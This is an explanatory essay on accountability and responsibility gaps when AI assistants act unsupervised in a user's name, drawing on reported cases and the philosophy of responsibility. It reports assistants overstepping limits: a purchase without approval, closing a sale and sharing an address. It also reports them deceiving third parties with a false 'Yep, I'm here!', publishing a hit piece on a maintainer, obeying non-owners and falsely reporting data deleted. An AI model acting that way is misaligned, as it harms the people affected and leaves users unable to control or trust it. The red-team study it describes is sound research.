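# Accountability gaps and automation complacency when AI assistants act unsupervised in a user's name

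## What does it mean for an AI assistant to act in someone's name unsupervised?

An AI assistant uses a language model to carry out tasks through a user's accounts and tools, such as sending email, buying goods, booking tables and changing files. It acts in the user's name when other people will take its action as the user's own, as when it sends a message from the user's address or places an order on the user's card. It acts unsupervised when no person examines that particular action before it takes effect.

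Much of this is convenient and harmless, but it can lead to two problems. The first is an accountability gap, where an assistant does something with real consequences that no person decided on, so nobody can properly answer for it. The second is automation complacency, a term researchers first applied to pilots and other operators of automated machinery. People who have seen an assistant succeed many times may check it less than the stakes call for and miss its failures. Both problems begin with how an assistant turns a request into an action.

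### From a request to an action

A chatbot answers questions and drafts text, and the user does the rest. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses email to show how an assistant differs: a chatbot can help word a reply, while an assistant can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out a response and send it.

Both cases use the same kind of language model. The difference is the software around it, which runs the model "in a loop" (Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*). In a typical design, the software gives the model the user's goal, a list of tools (search the calendar, send a message, open a web page) and a record of everything done so far. The model outputs a next step, usually a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the details it needs, such as a recipient and the text of a message. The software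 carries out the call, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or a rule in the software pauses it to wait for the user.

The user sets a goal, and the model fills in most of the details in the steps it takes to reach that goal. Mint reported that makers often keep these steps out of view for convenience. If a request is unclear, the model interprets it during them.

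An assistant's tool calls reach the outside world through accounts. Some services offer a connector, a direct link that the user switches on once. For the rest, the assistant can operate a web browser on a cloud computer, signing in and filling out forms as a person would. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises this for platforms that have no clean programming interface. Makers take some care to protect credentials. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that its assistant can use stored passwords without the model seeing them, and that a payment service issues a one-time card for purchases. These measures protect the password and card number, but recipients don't learn from them that nobody read a message before it was sent.

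An assistant can act in a user's name without using the user's own login. Instinct, an assistant that people reach by text message, has its own email address for contacting companies and following up on returns, according to ENTER.CO's *Instinct por WhatsApp, así funciona el asistente personal*. A shop that receives a return request from that address, with the user's order confirmation attached, will presumably still treat it as the customer's request.

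The loop also runs without anyone present. Muse continues after the user closes the app because it runs on Meta's computers, not the user's phone. ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI product for longer office tasks, can act on a schedule or when an event occurs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. Some assistants begin work without a request. OpenAI's dots do "proactive research" when they have no task, but OpenAI limits them to reading in that mode, so they cannot send messages or change anything, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*.

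### The assistants of autumn 2026

AI assistants changed in the late summer and autumn of 2026, when several companies released ones that run around the clock, take instructions like a contact in a messaging app and, in some cases, are free. Little of the underlying technique was new. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) had already described a system with its own computer that could plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients.

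SpaceXAI opened an early beta of Grok Bot to paying subscribers on August 11, presenting it as "AI teammates" that work across apps and inboxes. Instinct's founder announced his product on August 26. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* lists its tasks as booking travel, buying food and tickets, starting and canceling subscriptions, and sending email. Instinct was still free and invitation-only after mid-November, according to OKDIARIO's *Instinct, el asistente con IA al que le escribes por WhatsApp*.

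Meta's Muse reached many more people. It launched in the United States on September 8 and is free for most uses. It can browse, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. The Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* cites an estimate of more than 10 million downloads in just over a month. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) announced its UK arrival in November.

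OpenAI introduced dots on September 29. They can use more than 4,000 apps for tasks ranging from restaurant reservations to invoices and software fixes. The first users were subscribers to two of the more expensive plans, and on December 2 OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month plan and to more paying users in Europe, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reported. Anthropic followed on October 21 with Claude Duet, a research preview for professionals and small businesses. It has a waiting list in the United States and checks the user's connected accounts every few hours, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*.

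Most of these companies say that their assistant asks before it does anything important. They draw the line in different places:

- **Muse** asks before sensitive actions, and Meta's examples are sending an email and making a purchase. It completes "low-risk" tasks without sign-off, as Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* noted.
- **Dots** start with built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add rules of their own, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.
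- **Claude Duet** has the most specific list. Anthropic designed it to check with the user before sending messages, paying for things, signing documents or deleting anything, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). It may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even if the user approves, and an automatic check clears other actions, as The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* explains.
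- **Grok Bot** pauses for approvals, two-factor authentication and payment prompts, according to NDTV Profit's *SpaceX AI, Cursor Launch Grok Bot In Beta As 'AI Teammate'*.
- **Instinct** does not hold every operation for a final approval, and ENTER.CO mentions a documented case in which it sent an email without asking first.

These lists describe intended behavior, and a rule can miss cases that its maker did not foresee. Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, told Mint that Instinct sends her an approval link for anything involving a credit card. After she returned a swimsuit and asked for alternatives, Instinct bought her a bikini without her approval. She says the approval step for cards did not apply because the purchase used store credit. This is one user's account, not a technical finding, but it shows that whether a user gets to approve a transaction can depend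 on how the maker defines "a purchase".

The lists also change with updates. In December OpenAI said that a dot had become "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", while still checking before important actions. Users will mostly welcome that, but it also means that more of a dot's actions will rest on earlier approvals.

### Before, during and after

A person can supervise an assistant at three points, and current products offer some version of each.

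Approval before an action is the only form of supervision that reliably prevents a mistake, if the request describes the action accurately and the person reads it. But the assistant has to wait for the person, who may be asleep or in a meeting.

Watching an assistant work suits long tasks with visible intermediate results. Users of ChatGPT Work can follow its progress, answer questions and change its direction, according to Android Authority. Rhein-Zeitung's *Assistent im Hintergrund* (2026) reported that users of dots can open the dot's computer to see what it is doing, and that the dot's profile shows its background jobs, several of which may run at once. But a message is sent instantly, so a person would have to be looking at the right moment, and someone who watches throughout saves little time by delegating.

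Review afterwards relies on records. Muse, for example, shows its user an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do. How much a review can repair depends on the act. Instinct once booked Benning a dinner on a night when she had other plans, and the restaurant agreed to waive its no-show fee of $50 a head, but she could not cancel the bikini order. An act that someone discovers only in a log was unsupervised, even if the log is complete. The log may still matter a great deal to whoever has to explain the act later.

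### Permission prompts and standing permissions

A user can approve an assistant's actions beforehand in two ways. A permission prompt asks the user to approve one particular action. A standing permission is given once and covers later actions of the same kind. Gumloop, a company whose software connects assistants to workplace apps, describes the usual arrangement in its documentation. For each tool, the user picks "Always allow", "Ask each time" or "Never allow". A programmer might always allow the assistant to comment on a project, require a prompt before it creates a new code repository, and forbid it to delete one.

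A hypothetical errand shows how the two forms combine. Nadia has theater tickets for Friday at 8 p.m. and has used her assistant for a few months. She types one sentence to it and goes into a meeting.

| Step | What permits it | Does a person decide this step? |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia writes: "Book dinner for four before the play on Friday and tell the others." | Her request | Yes |
| The assistant reads her calendar and messages to find the time of the play and the names of "the others". | Read access from the day she set it up | No |
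| It compares restaurants and selects an Italian one with a table at 6 p.m. | Searching needs no approval | No |
| It shows a prompt: table for four, 6 p.m., $25 a person for a no-show. Nadia taps "Approve". | Permission prompt | Yes |
| It messages three friends with the time and place. | "Always allow" for messages, from her first week | No |
| A friend replies that she cannot come before 6:45. The assistant moves the table to 7 p.m. | "Always allow" for changes to bookings | No |
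| On Friday morning Nadia opens the activity log. | The log | Yes, if she looks: she can still change the booking, but not unsend the messages |

Before she opens the log, Nadia has made two decisions. She made the request and approved a reservation. The current reservation is not the one she approved, and its 7 p.m. time may make four people late for the play. The restaurant and her friends will still assume that every step was her decision. If the assistant also picked the wrong Sam from her contacts, nobody noticed before the invitation went out. Mint reported a similar mistake when a mother in Austin used Muse to organize a birthday party. Muse merged two invited children with the same first name into one guest, and she caught the error only because she checked the list herself.

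When Nadia is prompted to approve an act, she can judge it with its details in front of her, but to grant a standing permission she has to judge a whole category of acts before their details exist. "Always allow" for messages covers "dinner is at six" and would also cover "yes, she accepts your offer". She could switch the permission off, but then she would have to approve every message, and for an errand this small she might as well write them herself.

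Limits on one account do not necessarily hold across several. Shane Mac, a startup chief executive, gave one Grok Bot read-only access to his bank accounts and kept another for work. Mint reported that his balances still appeared in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service, after the assistant confused chat groups with similar names. Read-only access prevented the assistant from moving his money but not from sharing what it read.

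### Responsibility, accountability and liability

When something like this goes wrong, people ask who is responsible, and that word can mean at least three different things. Suppose a florist delivers funeral flowers a day late because an employee forgot to load them into the van. The employee is morally responsible, meaning it is fair to blame her. The shop's manager is accountable, meaning she owes the family an explanation and has to face the consequences, even though she never touched the flowers. The company that owns the shop is liable, meaning it has a legal duty to bear the cost, here by refunding the price.

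If the employee had instead loaded the flowers on time and the van had broken down despite proper maintenance, nobody would deserve blame. The manager would still owe the family an explanation and could give one, and the company would still owe a refund for flowers that missed the funeral. So a party can be liable or accountable without being to blame. But accountability needs someone who can find out what happened and justify the arrangements that led to it. Nadia may struggle to do either for a message she neither wrote nor saw.

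Whether anyone can do so depends on oversight, meaning the arrangements by which people can notice, stop, correct and answer for what an assistant does. Nadia's taps and her look at the log are part of it. So are the maker's earlier decisions about which actions trigger a prompt, how the prompt describes them, what "Always allow" covers and what the log records. Meta also built a separate program, Sentinel, which must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet. A user can ignore prompts, but even one who reads them all depends on the maker to include the necessary prompts and word them clearly. Meta said it would make the permission prompt clearer after Muse, under an "Always" setting, gave a stranger its user's pickup address during a keyboard sale, Mint reported.

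## What is the accountability gap when no human decided the action?

In an accountability gap, nobody can properly answer for an act because no person decided on it. Somebody can nearly always apologize, say that the software did it, or promise that it won't happen again. Whether such a reply properly answers for the act depends on what answering requires.

### What answering for an act requires

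Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European officials and agencies, and his forums include ministers, courts, auditors and journalists, but the definition also applies fairly easily to a seller and a disappointed buyer.

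The relationship usually has three stages. The actor tells the forum what he did and, if something went wrong, why he did it. The forum then questions him about the facts or about whether he should have acted that way at all. Finally, it judges him. The consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like bad publicity, but they have to be possible, since otherwise the actor is only passing on information. For a similar reason, Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability. Publishing records does not oblige anyone to defend them to a particular audience, and neither does keeping an assistant's activity log, however complete.

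Accountability in this sense comes after the act, so a person can be accountable for an act they neither watched nor approved. The florist's manager can answer for the late flowers even though she never saw the van leave.

When an assistant acts and no person made the decision, much of the usual accountability remains. The person on the receiving end can still ask questions and complain, and someone will still face consequences, usually the user whose name is on the message. But the user can't fully explain the action. With a good log, he can report what the assistant did, but he can't give his reasons for doing it because he never had any. He can only justify an earlier decision of his own, such as using the assistant or giving it a standing permission. The size of the remaining gap depends on how close that earlier decision comes to the act in question.

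The assistant can also generate an explanation, which may be informative, but it cannot take the actor's place because it has no money or reputation to lose. A user can delete it or change its settings, but these are repairs rather than penalties.

Bovens says that when ordinary citizens deal with each other, it is usually clear who has to account for what was done. It is less clear in large organizations, where so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. This is called the problem of many hands, and an AI assistant can create a version of it in a sale between two private people.

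### The keyboard sale, decision by decision

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let the AI assistant Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day Muse had accepted an offer that Robb considered far too low, given the buyer his home address and arranged an evening pickup. The buyer drove half an hour and sent a photo of the entrance. At 9:27 Muse replied as Robb, "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left without the keyboard and gave Robb a bad rating. According to SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, Muse then apologized to the buyer for the delay, again as Robb, and only afterwards told Robb what had happened.

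Robb at first objected that he had approved neither the deal nor the sharing of his address, and early coverage such as TechRadar's *You gotta never do that again* reported it that way. He corrected this account after going through the records with Meta's team. During setup, Muse had asked for permission to message interested buyers, either once or permanently, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing a pickup address he had entered himself. The Los Angeles Times places the address in his Marketplace profile, but Robb had supplied it there too. He had still expected Muse to check with him before accepting any particular offer.

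| Step | Who decided it? | Who knew at the time? | Who could have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "Allow Always" for messages to buyers | Robb | Robb, who thought it covered less than it did | Robb, by approving one message at a time; Meta, by explaining the choice better |
| Entering the pickup address | Robb | Robb | Robb, by leaving it out |
| Accepting the offer | No person | The buyer, who could not reliably tell that software was replying | Robb, if he had been following the chat; Meta, by requiring a prompt before any deal |
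| Arranging the evening pickup and sending the address | No person, for this buyer and this evening | The buyer | Robb, if he had been following the chat; Meta, by requiring a prompt before a visit to the user's home |
| Sending "Yep, I'm here!" | No person | The buyer | Robb, if he had been following the chat; Meta, by blocking claims about where the user is |

Robb's correction closes part of the gap. If the buyer asks why he received the address, Robb can explain that he chose to enter it for buyers to use and to let the assistant message them without asking him, even if he regrets both choices.

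He has less to say about the offer. To Robb, answering buyers and agreeing to a price were separate matters. But in a chat with a buyer, accepting an offer can be just another message, so his permission to send messages also let the assistant make deals. Someone at Meta presumably decided what "Allow Always" should cover, but that person was deciding about a category of actions and knew nothing about a keyboard in Toronto, so nobody considered this particular offer.

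"Yep, I'm here!" is a different case because it is a statement of fact, and permission to send messages cannot make it true. Robb knew where he was but did not know the buyer was asking, and the buyer had no way to find out whether he was there. TechRadar quotes Muse's report to Robb, which states that the assistant could not verify whether he was at home. If Meta's Sentinel program was checking outgoing messages as designed, it also let this one through, in which case a second program checked the message but no person did.

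The stages of accountability also happened in the wrong order. The buyer judged Robb and imposed a consequence, the rating, before Robb knew there was anything to explain.

Meta promised a clearer prompt and said its review had found no breach of existing privacy rules. That is a reasonable answer about the address, but it does not explain why permission to send messages was enough to close a sale.

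Bovens lists four ways in which a forum can deal with the problem of many hands. It can treat the whole organization as the actor, hold the person at the top answerable for everyone, pick any member to answer, or ask each person to answer for their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest. In the keyboard sale, that would make Robb answerable for the permission and the address and Meta for the design of the prompt, but no one would answer for the acceptance or the false message. The buyer in effect held Robb answerable as the person at the top. A government minister held answerable this way can at least question the officials below about what they did. Robb could question Muse, but he learned what he had authorized only when Meta contacted him to go through the records. By then his posts about the sale were circulating widely, and a seller without an audience would probably have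 waited longer to hear from Meta.

### What the buyer, Robb and Meta each lacked

Philosophers have debated cases of this kind since 2004, when Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can predict or control them well enough to be fairly blamed for what they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that there are at least four gaps and that a machine does not have to learn to cause one. The keyboard sale fits the second claim rather well, because Muse's report described the message about Robb being home as an auto-reply, and auto-replies are much older than language models.

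One of the four gaps concerns culpability, or deserving blame for a wrong, which depends on what a person intended, knew or controlled. The false statement cost the buyer an evening and wronged him at least mildly, but Robb did not knowingly make it, and as far as anyone has reported, neither did anybody at Meta. Whether Robb or Meta deserves blame for an earlier choice is a separate question.

Moral accountability is broader and usually friendlier. People expect each other to answer ordinary why-questions, such as why someone was late or turned down a job, often with no thought of blame. The buyer could fairly ask, "Why did you tell me to come?", and Robb had no reason to give him. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace this gap to opaque models, long chains of people and machines, and companies that keep the details of their products secret. Their example is a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis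 to a patient because it came from a system she does not understand. The cause in Robb's case was more mundane, since he had misunderstood a button.

Public accountability, as they use the term, binds only public agents, such as politicians and civil servants. Neither Robb nor Meta is one, so strictly speaking this gap did not arise. It would arise if a city used Muse to sell old office equipment and a resident wanted to know why it had accepted a low bid. The two authors cite private contractors who could not or would not explain why their software had failed when some US states used it to allocate welfare benefits. Meta had a looser obligation to answer the press. On another of Robb's listings, Muse apparently suggested that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Asked about this by a reporter, Meta acknowledged the error but offered no further comment, according to the Los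 Angeles Times, so in Bovens's terms it supplied a fact without an explanation.

The last of the four gaps is in active responsibility, the forward-looking duty of people who design or use a system to ensure that it does not harm others. They may be unaware of that duty, or unable or unwilling to carry it out. During the sale, nobody was looking after the buyer's interests. Robb thought Muse would consult him before a deal, so he had little reason to follow the chat. Meta was better placed to notice that a permission for messages might also cover deals, and its promise of a clearer description suggests that the prompt had not made this plain. Robb took on some of the duty afterwards by disconnecting Muse from most of his apps, warning other users, and proposing that automatic replies carry the label "Sent By Muse".

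The same gap would have existed if the sale had gone well. If Robb had been at home and happy with the price, the buyer would have collected the keyboard and left a good rating, and Robb would have been credited for a deal he had not made, just as he was blamed for it. He would still have been unable to say why that offer was accepted over a higher one. This hardly matters for a keyboard, and nobody would have asked. But the same permission would have covered his next listing, and neither he nor Meta would have had reason to discover that they understood the permission differently.

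Robb and the buyer cleared up the misunderstanding, and the buyer bought something else from him. That repaired their relationship, but it did not make the first deal Robb's decision.

### An assistant with no known owner

Unlike Robb's buyer, Scott Shambaugh did not know whom he was dealing with. He helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and in February 2026 he closed a proposed code change from an account named crabby-rathbun. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had written up this task as practice for beginners. The account belonged to an assistant running on OpenClaw, open-source software for running an AI assistant on one's own machine. As Willison (2026) recounts, the assistant responded with a link to a blog post it had written against Shambaugh. The post was about 1,100 words long and appeared under the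 name MJ Rathbun.

For several days no one claimed the assistant. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the affair, Shambaugh wrote that law, journalism and hiring all rest on the assumption that people can trace every action to an individual. He rebutted the attack in public, although about a quarter of the comments he saw took the assistant's side. But he could not question anyone, because the forum had no actor to answer to it.

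That same week, the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. This too was false, machine-written text about a real person, but Ars Technica admitted the error, its reporter apologized and took responsibility, and the site's statement drew more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh considered this an example of the system working, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with and how to put pressure on them. By contrast, he called the MJ Rathbun assistant "untraceable, unaccountable".

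The person running the assistant came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an assistant could contribute to scientific software by itself. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online, and claimed not to know why the assistant had written it. The operator had supervised the assistant through replies of five to ten words. When it reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After the complaints about the blog post, the operator told it to "act more professional".

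Robb expected a question that never came, whereas this operator had told the assistant not to ask. The operator can therefore explain the arrangement but not the attack, and even the explanation of the arrangement is incomplete. OpenClaw keeps an assistant's personality in a text file that the assistant can edit. This assistant's file contained the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", and the operator did not know when the second line was added or changed. The operator had also switched among models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the assistant was doing.

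Outsiders can't check much of this. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the assistant acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He is the injured party, but he gives evidence on both sides. The account was active for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in, which supports the first possibility. However, outsiders have seen no logs beyond the public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, and the operator had good reason to play down their own part.

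If the operator ordered the attack, a human decided on it, and the only obstacle to accountability is that the operator is hiding. If not, nobody decided on it, and the person best able to explain the setup is still hiding. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Some such division is appealing because not knowing who should answer for an act is a different problem from nobody having controlled it, and Shambaugh may have faced both.

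The anonymous statement supplied some information, and The Decoder reported that it came with an apology, which Shambaugh found half-hearted. Shambaugh asked for the assistant to be shut down, and its account has since gone quiet. By staying anonymous, the operator avoided nearly all the consequences, including damage to their reputation.

### When several people can give the instructions

The assistants discussed so far each had one user, known or unknown. But an assistant that reads email or is in a group chat receives text from many people, and any of it may contain a request. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with six assistants running on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, with email, a chat server and the ability to run commands and edit files. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used them and tried to make them misbehave. In the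 study, an assistant's owner is the person who sets it up and controls it, a non-owner is anyone else who talks to it, and the provider is the company behind its language model.

The assistants carried out most of the non-owners' requests, even when a request had no evident purpose and did not benefit the owner. They mainly refused requests that looked suspicious. One researcher, claiming to be in a hurry, asked an assistant named Ash for a list of recent emails and received 124 records with senders and subject lines. When asked, Ash then provided the full text of nine messages that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another assistant refused a direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email, but forwarded the whole email when asked, including the number, a bank account and medical details.

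In the case that bears most directly on accountability, a researcher named Natalie, who was not Ash's owner, told Ash a made-up password in confidence and later asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so after some discussion it proposed resetting its entire email setup. It asked Natalie to confirm twice, and she approved both times. The reset cut Ash off from its mail, and Chris, its owner, had to reinstall the software by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email on the mail provider's website.

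Ash twice stopped to ask before taking a drastic step, but it asked Natalie, who had no authority over the mailbox. She made the decision and could give her reasons, so this is not quite a case in which no human decided. But if a colleague had written to Ash that day and received no reply, she would have complained to Chris, who had not known there was a decision to make. She would have had no reason to think of Natalie. When several people give an assistant instructions, the person who has the reasons may not be the person others ask, and the assistant's own report of what it did may be wrong, as Chris found.

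Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, so their study does not show how often this happens, and they gave early, error-prone software far more freedom than a typical consumer assistant has. They claim only that such failures are possible, which a single example is enough to show. They ask whether responsibility for the emails with the bank and medical details lies with the person who requested them or with whoever built the assistant without adequate safeguards, and they leave the question open.

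## Is anyone morally responsible for what the assistant did?

When an ordinary machine causes harm, it is usually easy to decide who is morally responsible, meaning whom it is fair to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes how an operating manual sets out what a device will do, so that anyone who uses the device as described takes over control of it and therefore responsibility for it. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

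Matthias argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement. In one of his examples, an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It learns by trial and error, so occasional mistakes are part of how it works, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally count as a war crime. He ruled out the designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself.

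Applied to an AI assistant, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harmful act only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The user neither controlled nor foresaw this act, because the assistant's model generated it while the user was doing something else.
3. The maker neither controlled nor foresaw it, because the maker knew nothing about this user's errand.
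4. Nobody can fairly blame the assistant, because it has no conscience and punishment means nothing to it.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So there is nobody whom it is fair to blame, even though people would blame a human who had done the same thing.

Today's assistants mostly don't learn in the way Matthias had in mind, since the model usually stays the same while people use it. But an assistant's behavior also depends on the emails, chats and web pages it reads, and Matthias had already observed that a programmer loses control to the environment in which a machine operates. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies the argument to language-model assistants. In one of his scenarios, a user sets a lawful goal and the assistant commits a crime to achieve it. The user could not predict the steps, the developer set limits without knowing the task, and a third party may have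 planted text that steered the model. Krook also mentions RentAHuman, a site where assistants hire people for errands. One posting there was for someone to bring "my human David" a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona, but people could also accept errands that contribute to wrongdoing without knowing it.

The claim that nobody can blame the machine also has critics. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes that societies could make some AI systems answerable for practical reasons, without first deciding whether they are conscious. It draws on maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship to pay for harm when the owner is far away or hidden. A court might similarly seize the money an ownerless assistant uses to pay for its servers. This could compensate a victim and would give people a reason to be careful about what they set running.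 But seizing a ship doesn't imply that the ship deserved punishment, so the proposal fills a gap in liability without changing who is morally to blame.

Some victims want more than compensation. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to see a wrongdoer punished but no one deserves punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the military version, in which a robot causes harm and there is no one to punish because no programmer, commander or machine is morally responsible. Danaher warned that people may then look for a scapegoat. The bad rating Robb received after the keyboard sale is perhaps a mild example, since his was the only name the buyer had.

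### Tracing the act to an earlier choice

A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may have had little control over the car at that moment. Few people would accept this as an excuse, because he had control when he started drinking with the car keys in his pocket, and he knew what could happen. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing". A person can be to blame for an act they could not control because of an earlier choice they did control, provided they could have foreseen where it might lead.

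For an AI assistant, the earlier choice is the user's decision to delegate a task or grant a permission, or the maker's decision to release a product with certain settings. The argument for a gap is based only on the moment of the act, when neither the user nor the maker was paying attention. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a view similar to that of the tracing theorists, arguing that responsibility gaps come from how people structure delegation, not from the complexity of the technology.

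Matthias partly anticipated this reply. He allows that the elevator manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without a proper warning. But he denies that statistics can establish who is responsible for a particular failure. Even if 97% of elevators run almost perfectly, he writes, that fact "is not a guarantee against errors". This demands too much foresight. The drunk driver also has only statistical knowledge, and he would probably have got home without hitting anyone. We blame him because the risk was serious and he had no good reason to take it.

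Matthias could answer that society does have a good reason to use learning machines. He argues that it cannot do without them, and mentions planetary exploration and medical diagnosis in places without specialists. That may excuse a clinic in a remote area, but it is a weaker excuse for someone who could have booked the restaurant himself.

Tracing is harder when it leads to several earlier choices that all look reasonable. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (2026) describes a hypothetical patient who follows a chatbot's advice on how urgently to seek care and is harmed by a late diagnosis. The clinician did not give the advice, the health authority had approved the chatbot for a less risky use, and the vendor disclaims clinical liability. Each has a plausible defense, and if all three are good, the harm traces back to choices that no one should have made differently.

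### Two users and one leaked diagnosis

What a person could have foreseen depends on what they knew, or could easily have found out, when they made the choice. Suppose Helen and Greg each run a small office and use the same assistant. In each office, a client asks to move a meeting to Thursday. The assistant replies in the boss's name that Thursday is impossible because Daniel, an employee, has an appointment at a cancer clinic. It found the appointment in the office calendar. Daniel had told only his boss about it.

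Helen had given the assistant one permission, to propose meeting times to clients. She had read in the description that it would send only free times. Greg had tapped "Always allow" on every setup screen without reading any of them. One of the screens was a notice that the assistant could use anything in his calendar and email when it wrote to other people.

The leak resulted partly from Helen's choice to let the assistant answer clients, which she could have done herself. But the risk she could foresee was a double booking, and she had an explicit assurance about everything else. If the maker knew that the limit sometimes failed, or would have found out through ordinary testing, the maker is to blame. If the maker had tested the limit carefully and this failure was new, nobody is to blame, and the argument for a gap succeeds in her case.

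Greg also didn't know this could happen, but only because he hadn't looked. He did not have to foresee Daniel, the clinic or the client. Anyone who read that screen would have realized the assistant might tell outsiders something private, and a careful employer would have changed the setting.

It is sensible to call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person in the user's position would have seen a real possibility of that kind of harm and chosen differently because of it. The kind of harm has to be more specific than "something going wrong", which every user foresees, but it can't be so specific that nobody could have foreseen it. The more serious the harm, the smaller the possibility can be. For example, people with dangerous pills should lock the medicine cabinet when children visit, even though most children will never open it.

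It also matters whether reading the screen would have helped. If the screen had shown only "Allow access for a better experience", Greg would have learned nothing from it. He would still have been careless, but his carelessness would not explain the leak.

Luck plays an awkward part here. Thousands of other people may have tapped through the same screens without harming anyone, and Greg was no more careless than they were. It would be odd to think him a much worse person because his calendar happened to contain a diagnosis. He still owes Daniel an apology and an explanation, which the others don't owe anybody. Helen should apologize to Daniel too, although she did nothing wrong.

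A different test comes from Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* She discusses avatars that use language models to represent a particular person, and she sets four conditions for holding that person responsible for what the avatar does:

- The person understands that the technology will shape the avatar's actions.
- The system has learned from that person's own data, or from data that suits them closely.
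- The person can veto its actions.
- It gives the person more control over the outcome than they would have without it.

If these conditions are not met, she would look to the organization behind the avatar, or accept that nobody is responsible. Her second condition fits most assistants poorly, because they write for their users without imitating them. The first would, oddly, let Greg escape responsibility by not reading, since he did not understand what he had switched on. Tracing handles his case better, because it makes his responsibility depend on whether he could have understood. Constantinescu's veto condition is more useful for assistants. It requires the person to be able to decide, at the start and at certain later points, how much to hand over, but not to control every small step.

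### Is the gap real, and does it matter?

Some philosophers reject the argument for a gap on other grounds. Johannes Himmelreich, in a 2019 paper on killer robots, disputes the assumption that a commander has no control over what an autonomous weapon does. The commander does not choose each target but does control whether the weapon causes harm at all. Similarly, Helen and Greg both controlled whether an assistant would write to their clients. This seems right, but Helen had as much of this control as Greg did, so it cannot explain why he deserves more blame. They differ in what each could have foreseen.

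In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can extend to new technology. In Constantinescu's summary of his view, there is no gap to bridge once the concept is clear. After the leak in Helen's case, for instance, Daniel can demand an explanation from his boss, the office can restrict the assistant, and its maker can correct it. People do all these things when they hold someone responsible. A defender of the gap might reply that Tigard removes the problem only by broadening the meaning of "responsibility". All of this could happen and Daniel could still be right to think that nobody had wronged him, which is what defenders of the gap claim.

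In a 2022 paper, Peter Königs asks people who worry about responsibility gaps exactly when the gaps occur and why they are bad. One of Matthias's own examples shows why the second question is harder than it looks. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. If that is acceptable, it is not obvious why a blameless error by an assistant would threaten morality.

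One difference is that Daniel took no part in the decision to use the assistant and gained nothing from it. That is a good reason to compensate him, but insurance could cover this without anyone being guilty. For honest mistakes of this size, Königs's relaxed attitude seems reasonable. It is less convincing if people can use a responsibility gap to avoid blame they would otherwise deserve, or if others respond to the lack of a culprit by blaming someone who doesn't deserve it.

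### When blame lands on the nearest person

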